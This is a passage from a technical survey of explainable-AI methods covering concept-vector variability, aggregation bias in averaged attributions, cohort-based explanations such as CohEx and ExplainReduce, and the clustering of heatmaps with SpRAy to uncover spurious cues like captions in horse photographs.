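This calculation treats the concept vector as fixed, but a new set of random images produces a different vector. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, analyse how much the vector changes if the investigator keeps the same concept images and draws a new batch of $N$ random ones. For logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, they prove under fairly mild conditions that

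$$\sqrt{N}\,(v_N - v_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma),$$

where $v_N$ is the vector learned with $N$ random images, before any rescaling, and $v_\infty$ is the vector it approaches as $N$ grows. The variance of the vector, added up over all the units in the layer, therefore falls in proportion to $1/N$. The concept sensitivity of an input is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so its variance falls at the same rate.

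Wenkmann and Garreau tested this on images, tables, text and models that combine images with text. They computed 50 vectors for each of several values of $N$ between 10 and 300, repeated this ten times, and fitted a curve of the form $a/N + b$ to the variance. The table shows their curves for one layer of ResNet-50 and the curves' values at 30 and 300 random images. The hinge-loss classifier is the default in the original TCAV code. Difference of means subtracts the average activations of the random images from those of the concept images. The last row is for Crabbé and van der Schaar's concept regions.

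| Method | Fitted variance | $N = 30$ | $N = 300$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | $7.71/N + 0.0999$ | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Hinge loss | $3.01/N + 0.488$ | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Difference of means | $7.24/N + 0.0106$ | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Concept regions | $3.3/N + 0.0225$ | 0.13 | 0.03 |

The methods may scale their results differently, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. For difference of means, the variance falls almost as quickly as $1/N$. With the hinge loss, ten times as many random images reduce the variance by only about 15%. Training the hinge-loss classifier is partly random, which may explain some of the remaining variation.

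TCAV scores do not always become more stable as the vector does. The score depends only on the sign of each input's concept sensitivity, and some inputs have a sensitivity at or so near zero that a tiny change in the vector can reverse its sign. In theory, only inputs with a sensitivity of exactly zero keep changing sign however large $N$ is, but with a few hundred random images, inputs with a sensitivity close to zero can also keep changing sign.

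According to the fitted curves for the images in this experiment, the standard deviation of a TCAV score falls only from about 0.05 with 30 random images to 0.04 with 300. In one layer of a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, it falls from about 0.18 to 0.15. With that much variation, an investigator could get a score of 0.7 in one run and conclude that a concept supports the class, then get 0.5 in the next and conclude that it has no consistent effect.

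Averaging the scores over $s$ runs with separate random images divides this variance by $s$. With 30 runs, a standard deviation of 0.15 falls to about 0.03. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend many runs with a modest number of random images for a stable TCAV score. Someone who needs the vector itself should use difference of means with as many random images as possible.

The runs still share their concept images. *Explaining Explainability* (2024), for example, learns 30 vectors for each concept by default, all from the same set. If those images are unrepresentative, the average score may be very stable and still describe something other than the intended concept. Adding more random images does not remove this error or the effects of correlated concepts.

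### Using a group's average for one of its members

People often use a group explanation to draw conclusions about a single member, such as a new zebra photograph. The photograph may differ from the average, which adds an error that its own explanation would not have. Suppose the members' true scores vary around the group's mean with variance $\tau^2$. The expected squared errors for the new photograph are then approximately

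$$\underbrace{\tau^2 + \text{Var}(\bar e) + b^2}_{\text{group average}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\sigma^2 + b^2}_{\text{its own explanation}} .$$

With the earlier values of $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\text{Var}(\bar e) = 0.136$, the group average is more accurate if $\tau^2$ is less than about 0.86. The average is likely to be better if stripes have a similar influence in all the photographs. If stripes raise the zebra score in some photographs and lower it in others, an explanation of the single photograph may be more accurate, even if it is noisy.

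An investigator can estimate $\tau^2$. The scores within a group vary partly because the members differ and partly because of noise, so their variance is about $\tau^2 + \sigma^2(1-\rho)$. Repeating the calculation with new random samples gives an estimate of the noise. If the variance within the group is 1.2 and noise contributes 0.9, $\tau^2$ is about 0.3, and the group average is the better choice.

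The bias $b$ appears in both errors, so it does not affect the choice between the two explanations as long as they use the same local method. A group explanation is less biased only if it is calculated differently, for example by comparing the input with members of the group instead of the whole population. For concept-based scores, the repeated runs should also use new concept images. Otherwise every run has the same error in the concept vector, and the variation between runs will not show it.

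## What a whole-model average hides

An average over many inputs can be calculated correctly and still describe none of them. This risk is greatest for an explanation of a whole model, which combines the most varied inputs, but a single class can also contain inputs that the network treats in opposite ways.

### A caption that matters in one photograph out of ten

Suppose an investigator has 1,000 photographs of tractors, of which 100 come from an agency that prints a caption in the corner. In the training data, such captions appeared mostly on tractors, so the caption is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label but has nothing to do with the task. The investigator learns a concept vector for "caption in the corner" and calculates the concept sensitivity of the tractor score for each photograph. The sensitivity is −0.1 for each of the 900 photographs without a caption and +2.0 for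 each of the 100 with one.

The TCAV score, the share of photographs with a positive sensitivity, is 0.10. The mean sensitivity is

$$\frac{900 \times (-0.1) + 100 \times 2.0}{1000} = \frac{-90 + 200}{1000} = 0.11 .$$

Captions seem to usually count against "tractor" according to the TCAV score, but to support it slightly according to the mean. An auditor looking for cues the network relies on would probably dismiss the caption based on either number. But no photograph has a sensitivity near the mean of 0.11. If the captioned photographs had a sensitivity of +0.9 instead of +2.0, the positive and negative values would cancel and the mean would be exactly 0. Averaging the absolute values prevents this, but the result, 0.29, still doesn't match any photograph.

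Splitting the photographs by whether they have a caption gives one group a TCAV score of 0 and a mean of −0.1, and the other a score of 1 and a mean of 2.0. Each number now describes every member of its group. Counting signs across all the photographs hides a strong influence because few of them show it, whereas in the experiment with coloured bars in *Best of both worlds*, counting signs made an irrelevant concept appear important.

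A network could behave like this if it has a unit that responds only when the evidence for a caption passes a threshold. In a photograph without a caption, a small step along the concept vector leaves the evidence below the threshold and has almost no effect. The value of −0.1 therefore doesn't show that captions are harmless for the other 900 photographs. Adding a complete caption to one of them could push the evidence past the threshold and raise the tractor score considerably.

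### How much a split gains

The law of total variance gives the benefit of a split. If $S$ is the sensitivity of a randomly chosen photograph and $G$ is its group, then

$$\text{Var}(S) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(S \mid G)\big]}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid G]\big)}_{\text{between groups}} .$$

When a single mean describes all the photographs, its average squared error equals the total variance. Giving each group its own mean reduces that error by the variance between groups, leaving only the variance within groups.

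For the tractors, the total variance is

$$0.9 \times (-0.1 - 0.11)^2 + 0.1 \times (2.0 - 0.11)^2 \approx 0.397 .$$

Splitting by caption leaves no variance within either group, so the gain is the full 0.397. Splitting by time of day gains nothing if captions are equally common in daytime and evening photographs, because both groups then have a mean of 0.11. A split helps only if the network treats the photographs in the two groups differently.

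Mistakes in assigning photographs to groups greatly reduce the gain. Suppose a caption detector finds 80 of the 100 captions and wrongly reports a caption in 20 of the 900 photographs that have none. The group means become 1.58 and −0.05, and the gain falls by about 40%, to 0.240, even though only 4% of the photographs are in the wrong group.

Splitting photographs into groups never increases the error measured on those same photographs, so even a random split appears to help. Dividing $n$ photographs at random into $k$ groups explains, on average, $(k-1)/(n-1)$ of the variance. With 1,000 photographs, that is about 0.1% for two groups and 10% for 100 groups. The investigator should compare the gain from a split with this figure or measure the gain on new photographs.

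The investigator first needs a reason to suspect that a split is necessary. *fmeffects* (2023), a paper on software for explaining tabular models, recommends listing each feature's average effect alongside its standard deviation and quartiles. A large spread suggests that the average is a poor description and that subgroups might help. In the tractor example, the standard deviation is 0.63, almost six times the mean. But the quartiles are both −0.1 because the captioned photographs make up only the top tenth, so someone who looked only at the quartiles would see no spread.

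Another option is to report separately how often a concept matters and how strongly it indicates the class. For image concepts, *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) measures the first with a prevalence score, based on how many images have the concept as their most important one, and the second with a reliability score. If the caption is the most important concept in every captioned photograph, its prevalence is 0.10, but its reliability could be high. A concept with low prevalence and high reliability is a good candidate for a spurious cue.

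### Interactions between features

*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "aggregation bias" when a global effect in a model of tabular data does not represent many of the individual observations. The usual cause is an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

Their example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals. To see the effect of the hour on one observation, one varies the hour $h$ and keeps the observation's other features $x^{(i)}_{\text{rest}}$ fixed, which gives a curve. A partial dependence plot shows the average of these curves:

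$$\bar f(h) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(h,\, x^{(i)}_{\text{rest}}\big) .$$

The average hides the fact that the curves for working days and other days have different shapes. *REPID* (2022), which introduced an earlier method for finding such subgroups, warns that explanations with this bias are usually not valid for many individuals. The method of Herbinger and colleagues splits the data step by step, like a decision tree, but uses whole curves instead of single numbers. At each step it chooses the condition, such as "working day", that most reduces the variance of the individual curves around their group's average.

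Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024), in *Effector*, measured how much splitting average effects improved the explanation of a neural network trained on hourly bicycle rentals. One average curve per feature reproduced 70.3% of the variance in the network's predictions. Splitting the effect of the hour, mainly by whether it was a working day, added 18.7 percentage points. The network predicted two commuting peaks on working days and a single leisure peak on other days. Splitting the effect of temperature added another 1.1 points, for a total of 90.2% after rounding.

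Their software keeps a split only if it adds at least one point to the variance the explanation reproduces. Splitting the effect of "working day" by hour would have added 5.5 points on its own, but it added nothing once the effect of hour had been split by working day, because both splits describe the same interaction. This rule keeps explanations short, but it can omit rare effects, since a spurious cue in a few inputs may account for less than one point of the variance.

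These methods for tabular data all explain input features, but the same logic applies to concepts if one replaces a feature's effect with a concept sensitivity.

### Local and averaged attributions in a language model

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compares averaged attributions with local ones in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Xie and Al-Moubayed used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features to describe one layer's activations on sentences from film reviews. They then trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from these features whether a sentence was positive or negative. They used SHAP to divide each classifier's output among the features, and averaged each feature's attribution over 2,000 sentences.

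To measure what the features do in GPT-2 itself, Xie and Al-Moubayed set one feature at a time to zero and recorded how this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. For each of 100 sentences, they tested the 20 features with the largest local attributions and the 20 with the largest averaged ones. The table shows the average rank correlation between attributions and measured effects. A correlation of 1 means the attributions rank the features in the same order as the measured effects, and 0 means they don't help predict that order.

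| Classifier | Features compared | Predicted quantity | Local | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All | Size of effect | 0.41 | −0.27 |
| Linear | All | Direction of effect | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| Linear | Active only | Size of effect | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Linear | Active only | Direction of effect | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Network | All | Size of effect | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| Network | All | Direction of effect | 0.10 | −0.24 |
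| Network | Active only | Size of effect | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Network | Active only | Direction of effect | 0.09 | −0.44 |

Across all features, local attributions were much better. But most features with large averaged attributions were inactive in any given sentence, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. Local attributions had an advantage simply because they depend on which features are active in the sentence.

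Among active features only, local attributions no longer predicted the size of the effect better than averaged attributions did. With the linear classifier, the remaining difference could be due to chance, while with the network, averaged attributions were clearly better. Local attributions still predicted the direction of the effect better with both classifiers.

Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction. Their formula for the linear classifier suggests a more specific reason. The local attribution of feature $j$ is

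$$\phi_j(x) = w_j\,(x_j - \mu_j) ,$$

where $w_j$ is the classifier's weight and $\mu_j$ is the feature's average activation in 100 comparison sentences. The averaged attribution is therefore $w_j(\bar x_j - \mu_j)$, where $\bar x_j$ is the average activation in the 2,000 sentences. Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same collection, so $\bar x_j$ and $\mu_j$ should be nearly equal, and the sign of their difference is largely a matter of chance.

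A feature with a weight of 2 might have an activation of 1 in 10% of sentences and 0 in the rest. With $\mu_j = 0.1$, its attribution is 1.8 where it is active and −0.2 elsewhere, and the average is 0. If 13 of the 100 comparison sentences happen to contain the feature, the average becomes −0.06. The feature then appears to count against a positive review, although the classifier uses it as evidence for one.

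The wrong sign would also recur in every test sentence, because all of them share the same comparison set. This could explain why the correlations for direction are negative rather than close to zero. For the same reason, the very small p-values in the study do not rule out an accident of that one set. In a separate test that increased features instead of removing them, the weights of the linear classifier predicted direction with a correlation of 0.41. These weights are the same for every sentence, so a single score per feature can contain information about direction.

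For concept-based explanations, this is a reason to average over inputs that contain the concept. In the example, the average over sentences with an active feature is at least 1.7 with either comparison set and has the correct sign. An average over inputs with and without the concept may still rank concepts by importance, but its sign is unreliable.

The local attributions also predicted direction poorly, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.09. The results come from one model, one layer and one task. The correlations may be weak partly because SHAP explained the added classifiers, while the test measured effects on GPT-2.

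### CohEx

When nobody knows in advance which property separates the groups, an algorithm has to find them. R-LOCO does this by clustering losses in predictive quality. Meng and colleagues propose a more general method, CohEx, which can use different local attribution methods. They begin with properties that an explanation by cohorts (their word for groups) should have:

- A cohort's explanation should be close to the local explanations of its members.
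- There should be few cohorts.
- Cohorts should not overlap, because it is hard to describe what an overlapping cohort represents.
- The explanation should depend only on how the model behaves within the cohort.
- Repeated runs should produce similar cohorts, and adding one input to a cohort should barely change its explanation.

Let $e(x; X_j)$ be the local explanation of $x$, calculated with only the members of cohort $X_j$ as comparison inputs, and let $\bar e_j$ be its average over the cohort. CohEx looks for $k$ cohorts that minimise

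$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x \in X_j} \big\lVert e(x;X_j) - \bar e_j \big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sqrt{\max\Big(\frac{k-k^*}{n},\,0\Big)} .$$

The first term is the variance within cohorts. The second penalises having more than $k^*$ cohorts. CohEx finds the members of each cohort, but the user sets the approximate number of cohorts through $k^*$ and $\lambda$.

The algorithm picks random inputs as centres and assigns every other input to the nearest centre. It then repeats three steps:

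1. Recalculate every local explanation using only the members of its cohort.
2. Average the explanations in each cohort.
3. Add or remove centres to make the explanations within each cohort more alike.

The algorithm stops when the error no longer falls, then restarts from other random centres and keeps the best result. It must recalculate the explanations of a cohort's members because they change when the cohort's membership changes.

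Meng and colleagues tested CohEx on artificial patient data, bicycle rentals and 200 images of the handwritten digits 7 and 9, asking for four cohorts each time. To measure how much a cohort's explanation depended on the model's behaviour outside that cohort, they randomly altered the model's outputs there and recorded how much the explanation changed. The table shows the results for bicycle rentals with SHAP. VINE clusters explanations by similarity alone, so inputs that lie far apart can share a cohort.

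| Method | Variation within cohorts | Dependence on outside behaviour | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 0.66 | 3.60 | 80% |
| *REPID*, adapted to SHAP | 1.16 | 2.53 | 100% |
| CohEx without recalculation | 0.48 | 3.19 | 39% |
| CohEx | 0.32 | 0.50 | 44% |

The large drop in the middle column is good evidence for recalculating the explanations. The first column is harder to interpret, because CohEx changes the explanations as well as the groups. Shapley values tend to shrink when the comparison inputs resemble one another, so some of the lower variation could come from smaller scores. CohEx also did not have the lowest variation on the patient data with SHAP, where it reached 0.009 while VINE and REPID reached almost zero.

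CohEx's main weakness is that a user who runs it twice can get noticeably different cohorts. Agreement between runs was 44%, on a scale where identical cohorts score 100% and random ones about 0%. On the bicycle data with LIME, agreement was close to zero for all four methods. Meng and colleagues list unstable cohorts and long running times among CohEx's limitations.

In these experiments, CohEx explained input features, including the pixels of the digits, rather than concepts. If it were applied to concept sensitivities, the recalculation would not change them, because a gradient does not depend on comparison inputs. The recalculation could change integrated conceptual sensitivity if the baseline were the cohort's average activations.

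### ExplainReduce

A local explanation often fits many inputs besides the one it was made for. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) uses this to replace hundreds of local explanations with a few. The method requires explanations that can make predictions, such as the linear models that LIME fits. It generates a large set of local models $g_i$ and selects a subset $P$, the proxy set, to stand in for the whole set.

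One criterion for the selection is coverage, the share of inputs for which at least one proxy comes within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the original model's output:

$$C(P,\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\Big\{\, j : \min_{i \in P}\, \ell\big(g_i(x_j), f(x_j)\big) \le \varepsilon \Big\}\Big| .$$

Here $\ell$ measures the difference between two outputs. Another criterion is the average loss when the best proxy explains each input, and a third combines the first two. Checking every possible subset would take too long, so the algorithm starts with no proxies and repeatedly adds the one that improves the result most. For coverage, this method is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible result, and in the experiments it came close to that best result.

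Seppäläinen and colleagues explained neural networks, random forests and other models on twelve datasets. On many of the datasets, about five proxies reproduced the model's outputs on new inputs as well, or nearly as well, as 500 local explanations did. Using more than five brought little further improvement. For a model that classifies particle jets, they reduced 500 explanations to four proxies, which agreed with physical theory about how jets from quarks and gluons differ.

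This method groups inputs that share a best proxy. For a new input, the original model's output could be used to find the best proxy, but the experiments used the proxy of the nearest training input, which can fit poorly. On a personal income dataset, a single linear model for all inputs was more accurate on new inputs than the full set of local models, even though the single model was within the tolerance for only about 60% of the data.

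Coverage can also hide rare groups. In the tractor example, suppose a proxy covers a photograph if it gives roughly the right concept sensitivity. One proxy with a value of −0.1 then covers 90% of the photographs. A user who considers 90% sufficient would stop there and miss the captions, so it is worth examining the inputs that no proxy covers.

*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) applies a selection similar to that of *EXPLAINREDUCE*, but to concepts instead of input features. For each image, the method searches for minimal sets of segments that keep the class score at at least 90% of its original value when the rest of the image is blurred. It then replaces the segments with the names of parts, which gives rules such as "head, wing and beak". The algorithm first selects the rule that covers the most images of the class, then the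 one that covers the most remaining images, and so on.

The result is a short list of rules with the share of new images that each one covers. Its accuracy depends on the part names. An algorithm transfers these names from a small set of labelled images and gets them right 84% of the time on average. A rule can also hold for several classes, so "head and wing" may be enough for the network to recognise a bee-eater even though the same rule also holds for other birds.

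### How many groups to use

Researchers have several ways to set the number of groups. Setzu and colleagues describe ε-maps, a method that keeps dividing a group until the variance of its explanations falls below a chosen threshold. *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) uses the silhouette score, which is high when items are close to their own cluster and far from the others. For local models of the fuel consumption of 157 cars, this method gave three clusters. The study then refitted the models 100 times with random changes and recorded how often each pair of cars ended up in the same cluster. It based the final groups on these frequencies so that they would not depend on a single run. The same precaution might help with CohEx's unstable cohorts.

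One objection to semi-local explanations is that they become a list of local ones if there are enough groups. This is true in the extreme case. Meng and colleagues note that CohEx gives a global explanation if $k^*$ is 1 and local explanations if $k^*$ equals the number of inputs. Someone could therefore make any group explanation look accurate by adding groups.

Every additional group makes the explanation longer, so it has to improve faithfulness enough to justify the added length. The definition of an explanation in the first section includes a limit on complexity. For a set of groups, that limit applies to all their explanations together, so 1,000 explanations of one image each would exceed it even if every one were perfectly faithful.

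With noisy explanations, too many groups also reduce accuracy. Suppose every measured sensitivity has an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the groups do not depend on these errors. If $\tau_k^2$ is the true variance that remains within $k$ groups, the average squared error of the group means, as descriptions of their members, is

$$\tau_k^2 + \frac{k\,\sigma^2}{n} .$$

More groups can lower the first term, but they raise the second because each mean comes from fewer images. For the 1,000 tractor photographs with $\sigma^2 = 1$, the errors are:

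| Groups | Remaining variance | Noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all photographs) | 0.397 | 0.001 | 0.398 |
| 2 (with and without a caption) | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 100 (further divisions of these two) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 (one per photograph) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two groups are best, and the list of local explanations is worse than the single average. *RHALE* (2023), a method for tabular data, similarly balances bias and variance to set how finely it divides a feature's range. If the local explanations had no noise, adding groups would never reduce accuracy, and the only reason to limit their number would be to keep the explanation short.

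A group explanation with a stated condition also covers new inputs that meet the condition. An investigator can test "Captions raise the tractor score in photographs that already contain a tractor" on photographs that nobody has examined yet. A list of 1,000 local explanations covers only the inputs already explained, unless someone adds a rule for extending it.

How quickly the error falls as groups are added depends on the model and the data. *EXPLAINREDUCE* found little benefit beyond about five proxies. Setzu and colleagues trained a separate linear model for each group, and accuracy within the groups kept rising, from 78% with about three groups to 89% with about 58. If the error is still falling after dozens of groups, the model may have no short explanation in terms of the chosen features or concepts, though a different set might produce one.

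## Finding clusters of inputs that the network decides in different ways

Researchers can find a split that nobody suspects, such as tractor photographs with and without captions, by clustering local explanations. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Compute a local explanation for every input, such as its SHAP values or a heatmap.
2. Write each explanation as a vector, with one entry per feature, pixel or concept.
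3. Cluster the vectors.
4. Inspect the members of each cluster and their average explanation.
5. State the reason that the members share in terms of a concept, such as "caption in the corner".

*Beyond explaining* (2024), a paper on predicting energy consumption, calls the space of these vectors the "explanation space". Each cluster is a group of inputs, so the reason they share is a semi-local explanation. CohEx uses the same approach but recalculates the explanations as the clusters change.

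### Similar inputs and similar reasons

Distances between explanations can differ greatly from distances between inputs. Suppose a network that uses captions gives three tractor photographs these attributions:

| Photograph | Wheels | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Red tractor in a field, with a caption | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| The same tractor and field, without a caption | 0.6 | 0 |
| Green tractor in a barn, with a caption | 0.4 | 1.6 |

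The first two photographs differ only in a few pixels in the corner, but their explanations are 1.50 apart. The first and third look quite different, but their explanations are only 0.14 apart. Clustering the pixels would therefore group the two field photographs, while clustering the explanations groups the two captioned ones.

Explanations also reduce the effect of irrelevant features. If a dataset has 50 irrelevant features, each with a variance of 1, they add 100 on average to the squared distance between two inputs. If two subgroups differ by two units in each of two relevant features, that difference adds only 8, which is easy to miss. Attributions for features that the model ignores should be close to zero, so these features hardly affect distances in the explanation space.

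*SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025) demonstrates this with simulated data. In one class, some inputs had a positive Feature 0 and a negative Feature 1, while others had the opposite signs. Clustering the SHAP values separated these two subgroups, which were not clearly visible in the raw data. Someone who already knew which two features mattered could have found the subgroups with a simple plot, so the explanations help by identifying those features.

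### Spectral relevance analysis

The best-known use of this procedure on images is spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues presented in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around it. Researchers use the name for models that get the right answer from a spurious cue.

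SpRAy uses layer-wise relevance propagation to compute a heatmap for every image of a class, then shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, 20 × 20 in the main experiments. It then builds a graph in which each heatmap is a node. Two heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked ($w_{ij} = 1$) if either is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours, and $w_{ij} = 0$ otherwise. Lapuschkin and colleagues set $k$ to the logarithm of the number of images.

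The clusters come from the graph's Laplacian matrix $L = D - W$. Here $W$ contains the values $w_{ij}$, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the number of links of each heatmap. If we assign a number $u_i$ to every heatmap, then

$$u^\top L\, u = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,(u_i - u_j)^2 .$$

This sum is zero only if linked heatmaps have the same number. If the graph has three separate parts, each part can have its own number and the sum is still zero. The matrix therefore has exactly three zero eigenvalues. If a few links join the parts, some of these eigenvalues rise slightly above zero, but a jump, called the eigengap, usually remains between them and the next eigenvalue. The number of eigenvalues below the eigengap indicates how many clusters there are. The eigenvectors give each heatmap a short list of coordinates, which an algorithm such as k-means uses to assign it to a cluster.

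Lapuschkin and colleagues showed how overlap between clusters affects the eigengap by drawing points from four bell curves centred on 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the curves did not overlap and the four smallest eigenvalues were exactly zero. At 0.4, the four eigenvalues were no longer all zero, but there was still a clear gap after the fourth. At 0.8, the curves overlapped so much that no clear gap remained, even though the points still came from four curves.

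In practice they used a rescaled version of $L$, which allows comparisons between classes with different numbers of images. A person then examines the classes with unusual eigenvalues, so the method is only partly automatic.

### The horse classifier

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two models that recognise 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises local image patterns statistically and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The famous horse example comes from the Fisher vector classifier, not the neural network.

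About a fifth of the horse photographs had a caption naming their source, and the Fisher vector classifier used it as strong evidence for a horse. This problem was not visible in the classifier's average precision for horses, which was 80.45%, close to the network's 81.60%. Horses were the classifier's fourth-best class, well above its average of 59.99% over all classes.

The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector heatmaps had clear gaps after the third and fourth. Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four clusters, in which the classifier relied mainly on:

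- the horse and its rider
- a source caption in a photograph in portrait format
- hurdles and other surroundings typical of show jumping
- a source caption in a photograph in landscape format.

For the original photographs and for the neural network's heatmaps, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which suggests a single cluster. The separate caption clusters therefore reflected how the Fisher vector classifier made its decisions, not just how the photographs looked.

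The researchers confirmed this by changing the images. The classifier no longer recognised the horse in a photograph after they removed the caption, and it predicted "horse" for a picture of a sports car on a meadow after they added the caption. Across the test photographs, the classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses when a caption was present, while the caption made little difference to the neural network's results.

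However, researchers had already found the caption by inspecting individual heatmaps. The horse example shows that SpRAy can recover a known spurious cue, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

Comparing a model's performance across groups of inputs is not enough to tell which features it uses. Both models seemed to recognise horses better in photographs with hurdles. The heatmaps showed that the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles, but the network relied on the rider and on the horse, seen from the front in mid-jump. Someone who looked only at performance would have wrongly concluded that the network also used the hurdles.

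### Image borders in aeroplane photographs

SpRAy also uncovered a strategy in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand. The network's heatmaps for aeroplanes had several large eigengaps. In one small cluster, the heatmaps were bright along the top and bottom borders of the image. The network required square inputs, so the researchers had filled the space above and below wide photographs by repeating the pixels at the edge. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to treat as evidence for "aeroplane".

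The original photographs also formed two groups, one of aeroplanes in front of a clear sky and one of aeroplanes on the ground. The border cluster contained only some of the sky photographs. A person looking at these photographs would probably have said they were similar because of the sky and overlooked the border.

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the explanation by making the images square in ways other than repeating the edge pixels. Every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score for aeroplane photographs. Random noise lowered it most, and plain sky blue lowered it less than cropping or a random colour did. In about 4,700 photographs without an "aeroplane" label, plain borders raised the aeroplane score relative to noisy or mirrored ones, and the effect was larger when the borders were above and below the image than when they were at the sides.

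This is stronger evidence than the cluster alone, because the researchers changed the suspected cue and measured the output. But Lapuschkin and colleagues found that most of the relevance still fell on the aeroplanes, so the result doesn't show that the network recognised them mainly by the image borders.

Clustering explanations can also group inputs that look different. In a recording of a network playing the video game Breakout, the screen images split into many small clusters because the wall of bricks slowly disappeared. The heatmaps formed only two or three clusters, which matched phases of play. One large cluster covered the early game, and another covered the final phase, when the ball bounced above the wall.

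### Where the cue is and what it is

A heatmap shows where a cue is, but not what it is. The horse classifier had two clusters for captions, which a person would call one concept, because captions in portrait and landscape photographs appeared in different places after the heatmaps were resized to the same shape. Different concepts can also fall into one cluster, since two heatmaps can be bright in the same place for different reasons.

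Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give an example of the second problem. They trained a network to recognise smiles in photographs that all had a watermark in the bottom right corner, usually a bolder one when the person was smiling. The heatmaps highlighted the watermark, but a viewer could not tell from one heatmap that the watermark's boldness mattered rather than its presence. Cues that cover the whole image are even harder to identify from a heatmap. A network might respond to both a background texture and a colour cast, and both would produce relevance in the same pixels.

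Delzer and Bender recommend computing the relevance in a deeper layer, where different concepts tend to activate different channels. This can separate a texture from a colour cast even when they overlap in the image. Summing each channel's relevance over all positions also removes the difference between captions in different corners, as in the clustering of concept vectors.

Rare cues can also be a problem for SpRAy. Delzer and Bender tested methods for correcting biased networks, some of which need labels for groups of images, such as smiling people with a faint watermark. They ran those methods once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. They report that SpRAy performed poorly when features were complex or some groups were very small.

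One reason may be how SpRAy builds its graph. With 1,000 images, the logarithm gives about seven neighbours per heatmap. In a group of five images, each heatmap has only four others in its group, so at least three of its seven nearest neighbours must lie outside it. Such a group cannot form a separate part of the graph, however distinctive its explanations are. Using fewer neighbours would allow smaller clusters but would also break up the larger ones.

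### From a cluster to a concept vector

Large datasets have too many classes for a person to inspect all the eigenvalues. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, therefore rank the classes automatically. For each class, they try several clusterings $C$ of the SpRAy coordinates and compute a score $R(C)$, which is high if the clusters lie far apart relative to the spread within them. The average over the set $K$ of clusterings is

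$$\tau = \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{C \in K} R(C) .$$

Classes with a high $\tau$ are the first candidates for inspection. A high $\tau$ can result from a spurious cue, but it can also occur when a class has several legitimate appearances, such as ships with and without sails.

The clusters supply concepts that nobody had thought to test, and Anders and colleagues then use concept vectors to check the cue. After inspecting a cluster, the investigator can use images with and without captions as a probe dataset, learn a concept vector from them and measure the network's sensitivity to it.

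Delzer and Bender point out that all these images should usually come from the same class. If most captioned images show horses and most others don't, the vector will partly represent horses. They prefer a vector based on the covariance between the activations $a$ and a label $q$, which is 1 for images with the cue and 0 for the rest:

$$v = \frac{\text{cov}(a,q)}{\text{var}(q)} .$$

Suppose a share $p$ of the images contains the cue, and let $\bar a^+$ and $\bar a^-$ be the average activations with and without it. The covariance is then $p(1-p)(\bar a^+ - \bar a^-)$ and the variance of $q$ is $p(1-p)$, so the formula gives $\bar a^+ - \bar a^-$. This is the difference of means that Wenkmann and Garreau recommend for a stable vector.

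### Concept explanation clusters

SpRAy compares only explanations. *Towards Linking Local and Global Explanations for AI Assessments* (Haedecke, Akila and von Rueden, 2024) proposes concept explanation clusters (CEC), a method that also compares the inputs. It starts with a local explanation for each input and looks for groups of cases in which the same patterns of features were significant for the model and the input data are also alike. It then describes each group by a combination of features that people can understand.

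A "concept" in this method is such a combination of input features, not a direction in a layer's activations. For text, it might be a set of words that together refer to one product. The method therefore doesn't need access to the network's layers unless the local explanations do.

A distance such as

$$d(x,y)^2 = \lVert e(x)-e(y) \rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert x-y \rVert^2$$

illustrates the idea of using both sources, where $e(x)$ is the explanation of $x$ and $\beta$ is the weight given to the inputs. If $\beta$ is zero, only the explanations count, and if it is very large, the result is close to an ordinary clustering of the inputs.

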